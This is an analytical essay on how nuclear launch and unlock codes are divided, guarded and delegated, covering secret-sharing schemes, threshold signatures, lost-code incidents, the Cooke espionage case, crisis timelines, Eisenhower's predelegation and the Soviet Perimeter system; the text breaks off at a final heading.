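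Some actions should require approval from each of several groups, however many members of one group agree. If a treaty requires two Russians and two Americans to approve an action, ten Americans should not be enough. The two countries can split the code into two numbers that add up to it, with each country holding one. Each country can then divide its number among its team so that any two members can recover it together.

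The example closest to the custody dispute is a missile battery with a dozen officers, which Simmons, in *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes*, calls plausible rather than real. In peacetime, only a commander at a distant headquarters can unlock the missiles, so an enemy who destroyed the headquarters would leave them locked. The commander could unlock them in advance during an alert, but that is when he would worry most about a mistaken launch. He could instead divide the code among the officers then, but he would have to send twelve secret numbers over crowded or damaged links.

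Simmons proposed handing out the shares in peacetime, in a form that is useless even if all twelve officers pool them. During an alert, the commander sends one more number, and from then on any two officers can unlock the missiles. One way to build this is to split the code into two numbers that add up to it. The commander keeps one, and the officers hold shares of the other.

Standing down is harder, because the officers may have written down the commander's number. Simmons therefore wanted the missile to change its code after each alert, or every day, so that the old number would stop working. In the version with two added numbers, the officers would also need new shares if any two of them had combined the old ones. Otherwise either of those two could act alone as soon as the next number arrived.

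### How many should have to agree

Suppose seven people hold shares. When an order comes, each has a 30% chance of being absent and a 1% chance of being corrupt. Assume for now that one holder's absence or corruption does not change the chance of another's.

If the rule asks for three holders, release fails when fewer than three are available. The chance that nobody is available is about 0.02%, the chance of exactly one is 0.36%, and the chance of exactly two is 2.5%, which makes 2.9% altogether. Misuse needs three corrupt holders. There are 35 ways to choose three people out of seven, and each trio has one chance in a million of being entirely corrupt, so the risk is a little under 35 in a million. The same calculation for other rules gives:

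| Rule | Release fails | Misuse is possible |
|---|---|---|
| One person has the whole code | 30% | 0.01 |
| 1 of 7 | 0.02% | 0.07 |
| 2 of 7 | 0.4% | 0.002 |
| 3 of 7 | 2.9% | 0.000034 |
| 4 of 7 | 13% | 0.0000003 |
| 5 of 7 | 35% | 0.000000002 |
| 7 of 7 | 92% | 0.00000000000001 |

Compared with a single holder, the three-of-seven rule makes failure about ten times less likely and misuse about 300 times less likely. The five-of-seven rule is far safer against traitors but slightly more likely to fail than a single holder. For a weapon that has to work, requiring three or four of the seven holders looks like the sensible choice. If a late release would do little harm, requiring five might be better.

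The number of holders needed to release the code also determines how many can block a release by refusing. Under a three-of-seven rule, blocking takes five holders, and under a five-of-seven rule it takes three. Shamir saw this as an advantage because a group can choose how to balance the majority's power to act against the minority's power to block.

In theory, adding holders reduces both risks. With twelve people and a rule of five, release fails 0.9% of the time and the risk of misuse is about 0.00000007. Each extra person needs a share, a safe and a place in the plan, but by these figures a government could make both risks as small as it liked.

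### When the holders fail together

That conclusion holds only if the holders become unavailable independently of one another. Suppose all seven work in one building, and there is a 5% chance that an attack destroys it or cuts it off. With a rule of three, release then fails 7.7% of the time instead of 2.9%. Moving to five of twelve would only reduce this to 5.9%, and no number of extra holders in the same building could bring it below 5%. If the holders work in different cities, one bomb can't remove them all, but they need working communications to combine their shares.

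A weakness shared by all the holders worsens the misuse figures even more. Suppose all seven keep their shares in the same model of safe, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that an enemy knows how to open it. Under the three-of-seven rule, the risk of misuse rises from 0.000034 to about 0.001. Raising the threshold to five would leave that risk at about 0.001 but increase the failure rate from 2.9% to 35%.

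The dealer's random numbers are a weakness shared by all the holders. In *Sharing Secrets Among Friends*, Schneier warns that these schemes are only as good as their random number generator. If a faulty generator always chose 17 and 29, holder 1 could subtract both from his 88 and get the code, 42, without anyone's help.

People can also fail together. In 2007, five groups of American airmen each had a chance to notice that six warheads were missing, and none did. Code holders who train together and answer to the same commander are likely to believe the same false report, and one persuasive officer may win over several of them. The very small numbers in the table are therefore best read as the risk from traitors who act independently, which is probably not the largest risk.

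### Signing without assembling the key

Shamir's cheque-signing machine reads three executives' cards, briefly reconstructs the company's signing key, and then destroys it. Someone who had tampered with the machine could copy the key before it was destroyed and then sign cheques without the executives.

With a threshold signature, the key never exists in one place. Each holder does part of the calculation with his own share, and a computer combines the results. Suppose that signing a message meant multiplying the secret by 5, a number derived from the message. Holders 1, 3 and 5 multiply their shares by 5 and keep the remainders after dividing by 101, which are 36, 53 and 18. They combine these as before: 15 × 36 − 10 × 53 + 3 × 18 = 64. This is 8 times the answer, so the answer is 8. Multiplying the secret, 42, by 5 directly gives the same remainder, but the holders got it without anyone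 calculating the secret.

In this toy version, anyone who saw the 5 and the 8 could calculate 42. In a Schnorr signature, a widely used type, the signer adds a fresh random number to hide the product. In the threshold version, each participant supplies part of that random number. The finished signature passes the same check as one made by a single person.

*NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited cryptographers to submit designs of this kind. Teams sent 60 outline proposals to NIST over three preliminary rounds. The proposals include FROST, which produces Schnorr signatures, and several designs for ML-DSA, a signature standard meant to withstand quantum computers. NIST had not confirmed a deadline for full submissions when it held the third round in the autumn of 2026.

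A threshold signature works only with a lock that checks signatures. A lock that compares a twelve-digit number has to receive the whole number, so a divided code must be reassembled at least inside the weapon, and often whoever types it learns all of it. Somebody therefore has to change the code after an alert. A signing key can approve an action without being revealed, so it can be used again for the next one.

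### Replacing the shares but not the secret

A thief could steal one share this year and another next year. To prevent this, Shamir proposes drawing a new curve that crosses the axis at the same height and giving each holder a new point on it.

The dealer can do this by adding a second curve that passes through zero, such as 6x + 40x². Its values for the five holders are 46, 71, 75, 58 and 20, again as remainders after division by 101. Each holder adds their value to their old share, which gives new shares of 33, 61, 25, 26 and 64. Holders 1, 3 and 5 now get 495 − 250 + 192 = 437, which leaves a remainder of 33 as before, so the secret is still 42. But a thief who stole shares 1 and 3 last year and share 5 this year gets 100 instead of 42. The dealer doesn't have to know the secret, because the second curve doesn't involve it.

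Issuing new shares leaves the code unchanged, so nobody has to touch the weapon's lock. Changing the codes of the American land-based missiles once meant visiting every silo, whereas new shares would only have to reach the holders. The holders must destroy their old shares, though, because any three of those still give the secret, 42. New shares also don't help if someone already knows the secret.

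Renewing the shares is also the safe way to remove a member. Shamir noted that a departing executive's share counts as deleted only if nobody, including the executive, can still access it. If the company can't be sure of that, it can issue new shares to everyone else.

### Dealers, deputies and threats

A dealer who makes all the shares knows the secret, so dividing it gives no protection against him. This may not matter much for one country's weapons, because an agency such as the National Security Agency already makes the codes. But allies or treaty partners may have nobody they all trust. Ingemarsson and Simmons thought this was close to the normal situation in business and between nations.

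Their solution needs no dealer. Three bank vice-presidents each choose a secret random number, and the vault's combination is the sum of the three. Each then splits her number into two random parts that add up to it and gives one part to each colleague. If one is away, the other two can add their parts to recover her number. A vice-president acting alone has only her own number and one part of each of the others, so she can't work out anything about the combination. The vice-presidents have more numbers to look after, but they don't have to trust a stranger with the combination.

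Succession causes a different problem. Suppose a weapon needs two shares of its code to unlock, and a commander and his deputy each hold one. If the commander dies and the deputy inherits his safe, the deputy can unlock the weapon alone. *Nuclear Command and Control* warns about this case and adds that banks face it when writing delegation rules. The usual solution is to pass each share only to someone who doesn't already hold one, and to renew the shares afterwards. In a war there may be no time to renew them, so planners would have to name the successors in advance and keep them apart from the other holders.

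The risk that someone will threaten a holder is a strong reason to divide the code, as long as the holders are apart. A kidnapper who seizes one holder gets a number that reveals nothing about the code, and he would have to find more holders before anyone raised the alarm. This protection disappears when the holders meet to use the code, because one armed group could then threaten them all.

A holder under threat, or a traitor who wants the release to fail, might also give a false share. In the worked example, if holder 3 says 52 instead of 51, the calculation gives 66, and the group can't tell from the result that it is wrong or who lied. This would be effective sabotage against a weapon that disables itself after too many wrong codes. Simmons pointed out that extra shares can deal with the problem. With a rule of three, a fourth share reveals that one is false, because the four points no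 longer lie on one parabola. With a fifth share, the group can identify the false one and still recover the secret. But this requires five of the seven holders to be present, and on the earlier figures, fewer than five are available 35% of the time.

A practical difficulty is that secure shares are hard to memorize. Simmons estimated that a share strong enough to resist any search by computer would be about 20 random letters and digits, which only a stage memory expert could remember. Most people can't reliably recall even 12. Holders will therefore write their shares down or keep them on a device, so the government will still have to guard safes, though a thief will have to open several.

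The hardest objection is that three generals can unlock a weapon with their shares even if the law does not allow them to use it. Simmons acknowledged that the law sometimes forbids delegation no matter how many people agree. His battery partly addresses this, because the shares are useless until the commander activates them. But if an enemy kills the commander first, the missiles stay locked, and if he activates the shares early, any two officers can launch without an order.

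### What nuclear forces are known to do

The public record shows that nuclear forces require several people to act together, but it contains much less evidence that they use Shamir's or Blakley's secret-sharing schemes.

American missile squadrons follow a two-of-five rule for launching, but the rule applies to the crews' keys and doesn't divide the unlock code. The Air Force does divide secret material when it bars any one courier team from holding all the components of a code, but the published rules don't suggest that some components could replace others.

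*Nuclear Command and Control* goes further, describing a backup system that lets combinations of officials or field commanders arm weapons in a time of tension. It says that the typical military application uses a two-out-of-n rule, with n large enough to allow for combat losses. It cites no document for this. It also claims that fear of a strike on the national leadership helped to inspire secret sharing. Shamir's paper offers little support for that claim, since it discusses safes and company cheques, although the US Office of Naval Research paid for the work.

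Simmons worked at Sandia, which designs the American permissive action links, so his papers are better evidence that weapons designers took an interest. They discuss warheads, treaty controls and remotely switched mines in some detail. They describe what code-splitting schemes could do, but don't identify a weapon that used one. Ingemarsson and Simmons write that splitting by addition was already "known (and used)", but they mention both enabling a weapon and opening a vault as possible purposes, so it isn't clear which of these "used" refers to.

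The Russian evidence is weaker. Stinson (1995), in *Cryptography*, cites Time magazine of 4 May 1992 for a system in which any two of the president, the defence minister and the Defence Ministry must agree. O'Reilly's *Threshold Schemes*, a section of another textbook, repeats this as a report without naming the three parties. Neither book shows that the system used a mathematically divided code, and three switches would fit the description equally well. If the report is accurate, the parties were not very independent, because a defence minister who controlled his ministry would have had two of the three votes without the president.

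## Can people be relied on to keep codes and cards safe?

Whoever holds the codes, people have to look after cards, keys and metal boxes for years, almost always without using them. They can lose these objects, let someone else learn a secret, or neglect the checks that would reveal either. The public record has examples of all three, but it includes only failures that somebody noticed and later talked about, so it can't show how often such failures happen.

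### The president's missing card

The fullest account of a lost card comes from General Hugh Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff under President Clinton. According to Shelton, in *Did President Clinton or One of His Aides Lose the Nuclear Codes?*, a Defense Department official had to check the president's card at the White House every 30 days and replace it every four months. On one visit, in about 2000, an aide said Clinton had the card with him but was in an urgent meeting. The official agreed to check it the following month, but a different official went that time and heard the same excuse. The department discovered the loss only when the card was due for replacement, and by then it had been missing for months.

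On that schedule, there were three inspections between replacements. If the officials had insisted on seeing the card, a loss could have gone undetected for a month at most, but because they accepted an excuse, it could go undetected for almost four. The schedule also suggests that the daily card printing Vice reported had not begun by 2000.

Robert Patterson, a retired Air Force officer who carried the "football" for Clinton, tells a different story. In the version repeated by Turley (2010), Patterson asked Clinton for the card one morning so that he could swap it for a new one, and a search of the White House followed. It was the morning after the Monica Lewinsky scandal broke, which *Bill Clinton ‘Lost’ Nuke Launch Codes for Months* places in 1998, some two years before Shelton's incident. Patterson blames the president, while Shelton says that Clinton never had the card and presumably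 thought his aide did. (Turley attributes to Shelton a story in which Clinton himself admits the loss. He has probably mixed up the two accounts.)

Shelton thinks he and Patterson may be describing the same incident, though he notes that Patterson's account covers a much shorter time. If so, at least one of them is wrong about the date and about who was to blame. If there were two incidents, the first did not lead the department to fix its inspections. Both men were writing from memory, Patterson in a 2003 memoir (CBS News, *Oops! Did Pres. Clinton Misplace Nuclear Codes?*) and Shelton in one from 2010. But both held posts where they would have known about a loss, and in both accounts the loss was discovered when the codes were being replaced, not during an inspection.

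Shelton writes that without the card the United States could not have launched a single missile, even if a thousand were heading toward it. That is probably too strong, because the card only identifies the president. Officers who followed the rules would have refused an order from a caller who couldn't answer their challenge. They might then have found another way to identify the president, or taken the order from a successor with a valid card, but either would have taken up some of the few minutes available. A stranger who found the card could not have used it to launch a missile.

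The department issued new codes within minutes of learning about the loss. It also changed the rule so that the official now has to wait until he has seen the card, however long the president's meeting lasts. Shelton and the defense secretary, William Cohen, were terrified that the story would reach the newspapers, and it did about ten years later. Other officials in their position would have the same reason to keep quiet.

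### What the inspector general looked for

In July 2021 the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD’s Notification Procedures for the Presidential Emergency Satchel* (2021) announced a review of how the department would alert its officials and respond if someone lost, stole or compromised the football, as the satchel is known.

The inspectors finished *Evaluation of the DoD Processes and Procedures to Alert DoD Officials* (2022) in October. The report was Top Secret, and the office released a heavily censored copy in May 2024. The inspectors found that the Joint Staff had sufficient procedures for alerting officials. The staff of the Pentagon's command centre practise regularly, and the Joint Staff records each month how often its emergency conference calls connect.

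They also concluded that nobody could launch nuclear weapons with compromised material of this kind. That fits what outsiders know about the president's card, but censors removed the reasoning. The censors left in an assurance from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to the Speaker of the House that there was "no chance" of an illegal, unauthorized or accidental launch. His assurance is weak evidence because he was vouching for his own organization, and "no chance" is hard to believe of any system that people run.

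The review's stated aim was to find out what would happen after somebody raised the alarm. The department handled that part well in 2000, replacing the codes in minutes, but nobody had raised the alarm for months. A good result for the alert procedures is therefore only limited reassurance that the same thing couldn't happen again.

### Asleep beside the code boxes

On 12 July 2008, three missile officers from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota fell asleep while guarding code components. CBS News' *Air Force Crew Dozes Off With Launch Codes* describes the components as large metal boxes that let a crew communicate with its missiles. The crew had finished a routine code change and was waiting in a rest area above the underground post to take the old equipment back to base. The crew's fourth member was in another room.

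The codes didn't need to be changed, because the missiles already had new ones. The boxes were also in containers with combination locks, behind a locked door, in a building with armed guards. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, only the crew knew the combinations, and the crew reported that they had fallen asleep. Investigators, including code specialists from the National Security Agency, found that nobody had compromised the material.

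The lapse was nearly harmless because the crew fell asleep on the way back, when it was carrying only codes that no longer worked. If it had fallen asleep on the way out with the new codes, the Air Force would have had to decide whether it could still trust those codes. The locks on the containers would have helped in either case, unless an intruder had time to force them.

The punishments were severe for a lapse that did no damage. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the three officers lost their certification for missile duty and part of two months' pay, and that the Air Force disciplined six others, including two squadron commanders. The secretary of the Air Force later ordered the three discharged. Senator Byron Dorgan of North Dakota had defended the airmen for doing their duty by reporting the violation. The discharges give other crews a reason not to report their own lapses,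 and an unreported lapse involving current codes would be far more dangerous than this one. But the Air Force was under pressure to restore discipline after several other nuclear mistakes.

The pressure did not prevent further trouble at the same base. In 2013, commanders removed 17 of the base's 150 launch officers from duty for at least 60 days. MPR News' *Citing 'rot' in ranks, Air Force sidelines 17 ICBM officers* (2013) quotes an Air Force spokeswoman who called it the largest such removal ever. The number of removals could mean that standards slipped further after 2008 or that commanders became stricter.

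### The lieutenant at the embassy

Christopher Cooke did far more damage without losing anything. He was a 25-year-old second lieutenant in Kansas and deputy commander of a crew for the Titan II, then the most powerful American land-based missile. He visited the Soviet embassy in Washington in December 1980 and May 1981. According to military sources in a Reuters report, printed as The Press' *Missile officer held* (1981), he had access to codes for ordering a launch and for authenticating the order. An officer in his position could obey the two-person rule on every shift and then repeat what he knew to a foreign diplomat, and no inventory or seal would reveal the leak.

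Cooke's commanders had a chance to stop his last visit to the embassy. Judge Cook's dissent in *Cooke v. Orser*, at the US Court of Military Appeals, sets out the generals' testimony. On 27 April investigators told the Strategic Air Command about Cooke's contacts with the embassy, and they soon asked it to cancel his leave, due to begin on 2 May. The chief of staff refused because it would have meant rearranging leave for the whole crew, and asked the investigators to watch Cooke closely instead. They lost track of him, and he went to the embassy on 2 May.

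Agents picked Cooke up three days later. General Richard Ellis, who led the Strategic Air Command, knew he would have to make whatever Cooke had betrayed useless to the Soviets, a process he called "negation". But the work was slow and difficult, and he wanted to find out exactly what had happened before starting. On 7 May Cooke signed a 17-page statement in which he presented himself as a naive student of politics hoping to improve US-Soviet relations. Some of the generals were inclined to believe him. Two days later, thinking he had immunity, he began to admit passing on secrets. Ellis started the negation on 10 May, almost two weeks after the first warning.

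The Air Force probably changed the codes, although Ellis's published testimony doesn't specify what the negation covered. The Christian Science Monitor's *No spy charge to be filed in missile data transfer* (1981) reported that the information was so sensitive that targets and codes for the Titans had to be changed. Reuters' sources played down the harm, saying that the codes changed often anyway and that a launch officer did not know specific targets. Routine changes make old codes worthless, but the Air Force would still have needed to replace current ones early.

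The Soviets could not have fired a Titan with a launch code alone, because they would still have needed the crew or its equipment. They might have used an authenticator in a false order, but the missiles were presumably aimed at the Soviet Union. They would have gained more by using knowledge of American procedures to recognize a real order or interfere with it.

The Air Force's need to find out what Cooke had revealed also kept it from prosecuting him. It charged him with ten counts of failing to report contacts with the embassy and three of passing on information, but the court barred a court-martial by two votes to one. In the lead opinion in *Cooke v. Orser*, Fletcher (1982) held that the command's senior lawyer had led Cooke to expect no prosecution if he confessed fully and passed a lie-detector test. Fletcher also worried that if the Air Force broke such a promise, future spies would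 be less willing to help investigators work out the damage.

If codes had been easy to change, Ellis could have changed them all on the first day and needed much less from Cooke. The Air Force introduced remote code changes for its Minuteman missiles in 2024, which should make this easier. But an officer would still know about war plans or the weak points of a missile after the codes were changed.

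It is uncertain how the authorities caught Cooke. ClearanceJobs, a website for people with security clearances, says that the embassy telephoned his parents' house after his car broke down, and that the call alerted the FBI. The site wrongly describes Cooke as a crew commander, so this story may not be accurate either. If it is, the government did not catch him through a routine check on missile officers.

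### Why five checks are not five times as good

The best-known case of neglect is the 2007 flight of six nuclear warheads out of Minot, which every check failed to catch. Defense Secretary Robert Gates dismissed the Air Force's secretary and chief of staff the following year. According to CBS News, he based the decision mainly on a report about another mistake, the shipment of four warhead fuses to Taiwan, but saw similar causes behind the flight.

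Suppose five checkers each have a 10% chance of missing a live warhead. The chance that all five miss it is one in 100,000 only if each checker is still 90% likely to notice it after the earlier ones have missed it. Two ordinary habits prevent that condition from holding.

One way checkers can fail together is by sharing a shortcut, such as the informal checklist that the Minot airmen used. Suppose that each of five checkers misses a warhead 10% of the time when following the official procedure and 90% of the time when using a shortcut. If they all use the shortcut on one day in 100, the chance that all five miss the warhead is 59% on that day and about one in 170 across all days. Yet each checker's own error rate rises only from 10% to 10.8%, so a manager who tested them one at a time would see almost nothing wrong.

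The other habit is relying on colleagues. Suppose each of five checkers misses the warhead one time in ten when he looks properly. If each looks properly only one time in five, because he assumes that the others will look, and otherwise lets the warhead pass, he misses it 82% of the time, and all five miss it 37% of the time. A single checker who always looked properly would do better than all five of them.

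The visits to Clinton's aides failed for a similar reason. Each official accepted the same excuse, so sending a second one did little good. Repeated checks are more useful if they can't all fail for the same reason. At a weapons store, one person could look inside the missile, another could read its serial number, and a third could compare the number with the records, without any of them knowing what the others had found. A supervisor could also plant an occasional dummy warhead where it shouldn't be, so that checkers sometimes find something and have a reason to keep looking.

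### What each kind of custody can tolerate

Losing a code and revealing it have opposite effects. After a loss, the rightful users may be unable to act. After a disclosure they still can, but so might someone else. The three ways of holding an unlock code cope with these accidents differently:

| Who holds the code | One holder loses it | One holder reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Several command centres | Another centre can send its copy | An outsider could unlock every weapon in that code's group, if he could reach one |
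| The crew | That crew can't fire, but others can | An outsider could unlock that crew's weapons, if he could reach them |
| Seven people, any three of whom can use it | The other six can still use it | The outsider learns nothing about the code |

(The second row assumes that each crew has a different code.) The table makes the divided code look better than it is, because it covers only one accident at a time. Shares may sit in safes for years, and unless someone checks them, several can disappear before anyone needs them.

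Suppose each of the seven holders has a 10% chance of losing a share in any year. If an inspector checks every share once a year, and the holders get a new set whenever one is missing, the chance that fewer than three shares survive until the next inspection is about 0.02%. Over ten years, the chance of this happening is roughly 0.2%. Without inspections, each share has a 65% chance of being lost within ten years, and there is a 54% chance that fewer than three are left, which is too few to unlock the weapon. The holders might discover this only when they were ordered to unlock it.

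A central command has fewer places to inspect, but a lapse at one of them can expose the codes for many weapons. A submarine crew that holds its own means of firing has to inspect itself while on patrol. In every case the inspector has to see the object, not just ask whether somebody has it, as the officials who visited the White House found out.

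## How much time does tight custody cost in a crisis?

Precautions that keep an unlock code safe can also slow its use. Between the first warning and the firing of a nuclear weapon, leaders have to decide what to do, someone has to prove that the order is genuine, the code has to reach the weapon, and a crew has to enter it. The first two steps would take just as long if the weapon had no lock, so keeping the code away from the crew adds only the time taken by the last two.

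### Thirty minutes in the United States

An attack by Russian land-based missiles would give about 30 minutes' warning, according to Harvey. Satellites would detect the heat of the rockets within minutes, and radars would pick up the missiles 10 to 20 minutes after launch. The American system relies on both kinds of sensor to guard against false alarms.

Suppose the radars confirm the attack at minute 12 and the president takes eight minutes to choose a response. Using the longer published estimates for the remaining steps, the sequence would run like this:

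| Minute | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The enemy launches |
| 12 | Radars confirm what the satellites detected |
| 20 | The president gives his order and proves his identity |
| 22 | The command centre finishes sending the message |
| 24 | The American missiles leave their silos |
| 30 | The enemy's warheads arrive |

The unlock code travels inside the message, so it needs no separate delivery. On the panel introduced in 1977, the crew had to set 12 characters. At one second per character, that takes 12 seconds, or less than 1% of the 24 minutes. If the radars didn't confirm the attack until minute 20, the president would have less than six minutes to decide, and removing the code would give him only 12 more seconds.

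A president may not need to hurry, because he could wait out an attack and still retaliate. Harvey points out that American land-based missiles now carry one warhead each, instead of the three or ten that were once typical, which makes them less attractive targets. A growing share of American warheads is also on submarines, which an enemy is unlikely to find. In 2013 President Obama told the Pentagon to look for ways to rely less on launching under attack, though he kept the option.

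The harder case is a cruise missile that a submarine near the American coast fires at Washington with little or no warning, just before an attack on the missile silos. Harvey writes that "we never adequately solved this problem". If the missile killed the president, the crews would have neither an order nor a code, and they would have to wait until a successor was in contact with a working command post.

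### Many hours in Europe

About 100 American B61 bombs are in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. *A Nuclear Veto?* (Majnemer, 2025) explains that under NATO's published policy, its Nuclear Planning Group must explicitly approve a nuclear mission, and the US president and the British prime minister must authorize it. The group includes every NATO member except France and decides by consensus. Even after a Russian nuclear strike, its members might disagree about whether to reply with nuclear weapons.

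During the Cold War, planners expected the release of battlefield nuclear weapons to take many hours. A request would probably begin with a front-line commander and pass up to one of NATO's senior commanders, who would ask for political approval. *No Annihilation Without Representation* (Michaels, 2022) uses declassified papers to show that the allies deliberately kept the decision process vague, which makes it hard to build a more exact timeline. The allies did not want to expose their disagreements in peacetime.

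Consensus is slow because it needs an answer from every government. Suppose each government has a 90% chance of giving a clear answer within six hours, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them answer in time would be 23% with the 14 members that took part in nuclear planning after France withdrew, and 4% with today's 31 members.

In 1963, the strategist Klaus Knorr proposed a faster way to make decisions for a planned NATO missile force. All 15 members would set policy in peacetime, but in wartime five of them would decide by majority vote. Three countries without nuclear weapons could then outvote the United States and Britain and order a nuclear strike, which Michaels considers hardly credible.

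In practice the Americans kept the right to skip consultation. In 1962 they promised to consult the allies about using nuclear weapons anywhere in the world, but only "if time permitted", and the allies accepted that a surprise attack on the United States would leave no time. A separate agreement with Italy, also from 1962, required both governments to agree before anyone used the American weapons there. Canada agreed in 1965 that in certain emergencies the commander of North American air defence could act without its authorization. Political consultation could therefore take anywhere from no time to several days, depending on how the war began.

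Delivering the codes would usually be much quicker. In the earlier example of 7,000 weapons in groups of 50, a full release needed 140 codes of twelve digits each. An officer reading them over a radio at one digit a second would take 28 minutes, and a machine would take far less. If a unit then needed five minutes to unlock each of four weapons, that would add 20 minutes. Against twelve hours of consultation, those 48 minutes would be about 6% of the total. (These figures are only illustrative, but the codes would have to travel very slowly to account for most of the delay.)

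Other obstacles have nothing to do with codes. American aircraft would drop the 20 to 30 bombs stored at Incirlik in Turkey, but the United States is not allowed to station its aircraft there permanently. They would have to fly in to collect the bombs, or somebody would have to ship them elsewhere. A host country might also close its airspace or order its own pilots to stay on the ground. Majnemer cites a survey in which most German and Dutch respondents opposed using nuclear weapons even in reply to a Russian nuclear strike, so a host government could face strong pressure to refuse.

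So a faster way of sending codes would save NATO little time. Tight custody becomes a problem when the codes can't get through at all, because the people who hold them are dead or unreachable.

### Headquarters that move

One remedy is to keep copies of the codes in several places. The United States has command centres in fixed buildings, road vehicles and aircraft. NATO also had an alternate war headquarters. Able Archer 83, a November 1983 exercise that rehearsed a nuclear release, included a move there from the permanent one, according to the National Security Archive (2013), a research group that publishes declassified documents.

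A surviving headquarters with the codes still needs someone authorized to give the order. If an attack cut the president off in a damaged bunker, an airborne command post might believe him dead and take orders from his successor while a second post was still in contact with him. The two posts could then send different orders, both with valid codes, and a missile crew could not tell which to obey. A government can reduce this risk by ranking its command posts in advance, but a lower-ranking post would then have to spend time confirming that those above it were out of action.

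### Handing out codes before the order

A government can also keep the codes at headquarters in normal times and send them out when the danger of war rises. *Nuclear Command and Control* explains that such arrangements were made because, beyond a certain level of readiness, planners could no longer assume that headquarters would stay in touch with commanders in the field. The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion might destroy the communications equipment.

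Giving crews the codes only at a set level of alert, rather than permanently, greatly shortens the time in which they could misuse them. If a country reaches that level for two weeks in every ten years, crews have the codes for 14 days instead of about 3,650. But crews are also most likely to be exhausted, frightened and misinformed on those days, so the risk doesn't fall in proportion.

Distributing the codes early could also make a crisis worse, because an enemy who detects it may think that an attack is coming. It gives no protection against an attack that comes before anyone raises the alert, so a government that wants to survive a surprise attack on its leaders has to make its arrangements in peacetime.

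### Authority given in advance

President Eisenhower made such arrangements before American weapons had electronic locks. The first authorization, which he approved in April 1956, covered air defence, where a commander might have only minutes to shoot down a bomber. American plans for stopping Soviet bombers eventually involved thousands of nuclear air-defence weapons, according to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010).

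In May 1957 President Eisenhower signed a broader authorization. Officials then spent about three years drafting and revising its instructions (published in Burr 2001). These allowed certain commanders, including the heads of the Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic, to use nuclear weapons if they had no time to ask the president or could not reach him. The authority applied only after a nuclear attack on the United States or a major assault on large American forces abroad, and it lasted only until the commander could reach the president or a successor.

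If Soviet tanks had overrun American forces in West Germany and the general in charge had been unable to reach Washington, he could have started a nuclear war himself, even if the Soviets had used only conventional weapons. Burr reports that Eisenhower had reservations about this but accepted it because American plans already called for using nuclear weapons early in a major European war.

Eisenhower worried most about how far down the authority might spread. At a meeting in June 1958 he said that giving it to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". The National Security Archive cites the commander of the US Seventh Army in Europe as an example of a commander who was not to receive it without the president's specific approval. Eisenhower wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. The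 secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, expected a leak anyway, and feared that the allies would then try to restrict American weapons or expel American forces.

The instructions to the head of the Strategic Air Command applied when he had authenticated a nuclear attack by procedures the president had approved and could not reach the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The State Department's text of these instructions, *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, is heavily censored. Its *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the Atlantic commander to list in advance every possible means of communication and try them all. Only after establishing that communication was impossible could he "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States". He also had to warn his bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets.

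In the published part of these instructions, silence counts as evidence of an attack, but it is poor evidence if the radio often fails for other reasons. Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, reportedly had delegated authority for part of every day because the link between Hawaii and Washington regularly broke down. If a link failed once a day on average and a nuclear attack came once in 30 years, there would be almost 11,000 harmless failures for every one that an attack caused. Even if trying the other channels ruled out 99.9% of the harmless failures, about 11 would remain for each attack. A sensible commander would want some other sign, such as a report of an explosion, and the censored pages may have required one.

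Felt reportedly also passed the authority on to subordinates who regularly lost contact with Hawaii, though Eisenhower had wanted to prevent such further delegation. If the story is true, delegation spread for a practical reason and not because anyone was reckless, since an admiral who can't reliably reach his subordinates by radio has the same problem with them that the president has with him.

Electronic locks later made delegation harder. A president who gives a general authority but keeps the codes in Washington cancels that authority, perhaps without realizing it. To delegate, he has to put the codes where the general can get them, and anyone who can misuse the general's authority can then use the codes too.

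The instructions apparently continued under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. In 1998 unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times that some elements of advance delegation still existed, but the White House would not comment.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union prepared for the loss of its leaders with a system called Perimeter, which Western writers often call the "Dead Hand". By most published accounts, the leadership could activate it in a crisis. The system then monitored for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and for a loss of contact with the high command. If it detected both, a small team of officers in a protected bunker could launch rockets that carried radio transmitters in place of warheads. As they flew over the country, the rockets would broadcast the launch order and the necessary codes to the missile forces.

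Former Soviet officers have generally insisted that people in the bunker made the final decision, though some popular accounts describe Perimeter as fully automatic. Perimeter reduced the need for a hasty launch, because a Soviet leader who was unsure about a warning could activate the system and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if he died. But once he had activated it, the decision could pass to a few junior officers who were cut off from everyone else and had only sensor readings to guide them. A false reading and a communications failure could together convince them that the war had started. The rockets also put the order and the means of carrying it out in one place, so anyone who took control of the bunker might have been able to launch much of the Soviet arsenal.

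### Is the insurance worth the risk?

Bruce Blair and Peter Feaver both warned that preparing for a strike on the leadership loosens control in peacetime. Such a strike may come without warning, so a country has to have spare codes and delegated authority in place beforehand. It therefore runs some risk of unauthorized use every day to be ready for an attack that may never happen.

Military planners have usually replied that an enemy who expects retaliation anyway is less likely to attack the leadership. Harvey calls the known resilience of the command system "a critical component of deterrence". Supporters of delegation can add that Eisenhower delegated authority to a handful of very senior officers under narrow conditions, and was very confident that they would respect those conditions.

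The dispute depends on probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose the preparations create a yearly risk of one in 10,000 that somebody uses a weapon without authority. If they also halve the yearly chance of a strike on the leadership from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, they prevent five times as much risk as they create. If that chance was already as low as one in 10,000, halving it prevents only half as much risk as they create. The same preparations could therefore be prudent in 1962 but reckless thirty years later if a strike had become much less likely.

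Secrecy weakens the military's reply, because a preparation can deter an enemy only if he knows about it or at least suspects it. The existence of Eisenhower's instructions became public only in the early 1980s, and Moscow did not announce Perimeter during the Cold War. Both governments accepted the danger of looser control but gave up part of its deterrent benefit. They may have relied on their enemies to guess, but then much vaguer arrangements would have deterred almost as well.

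### Calling off a release

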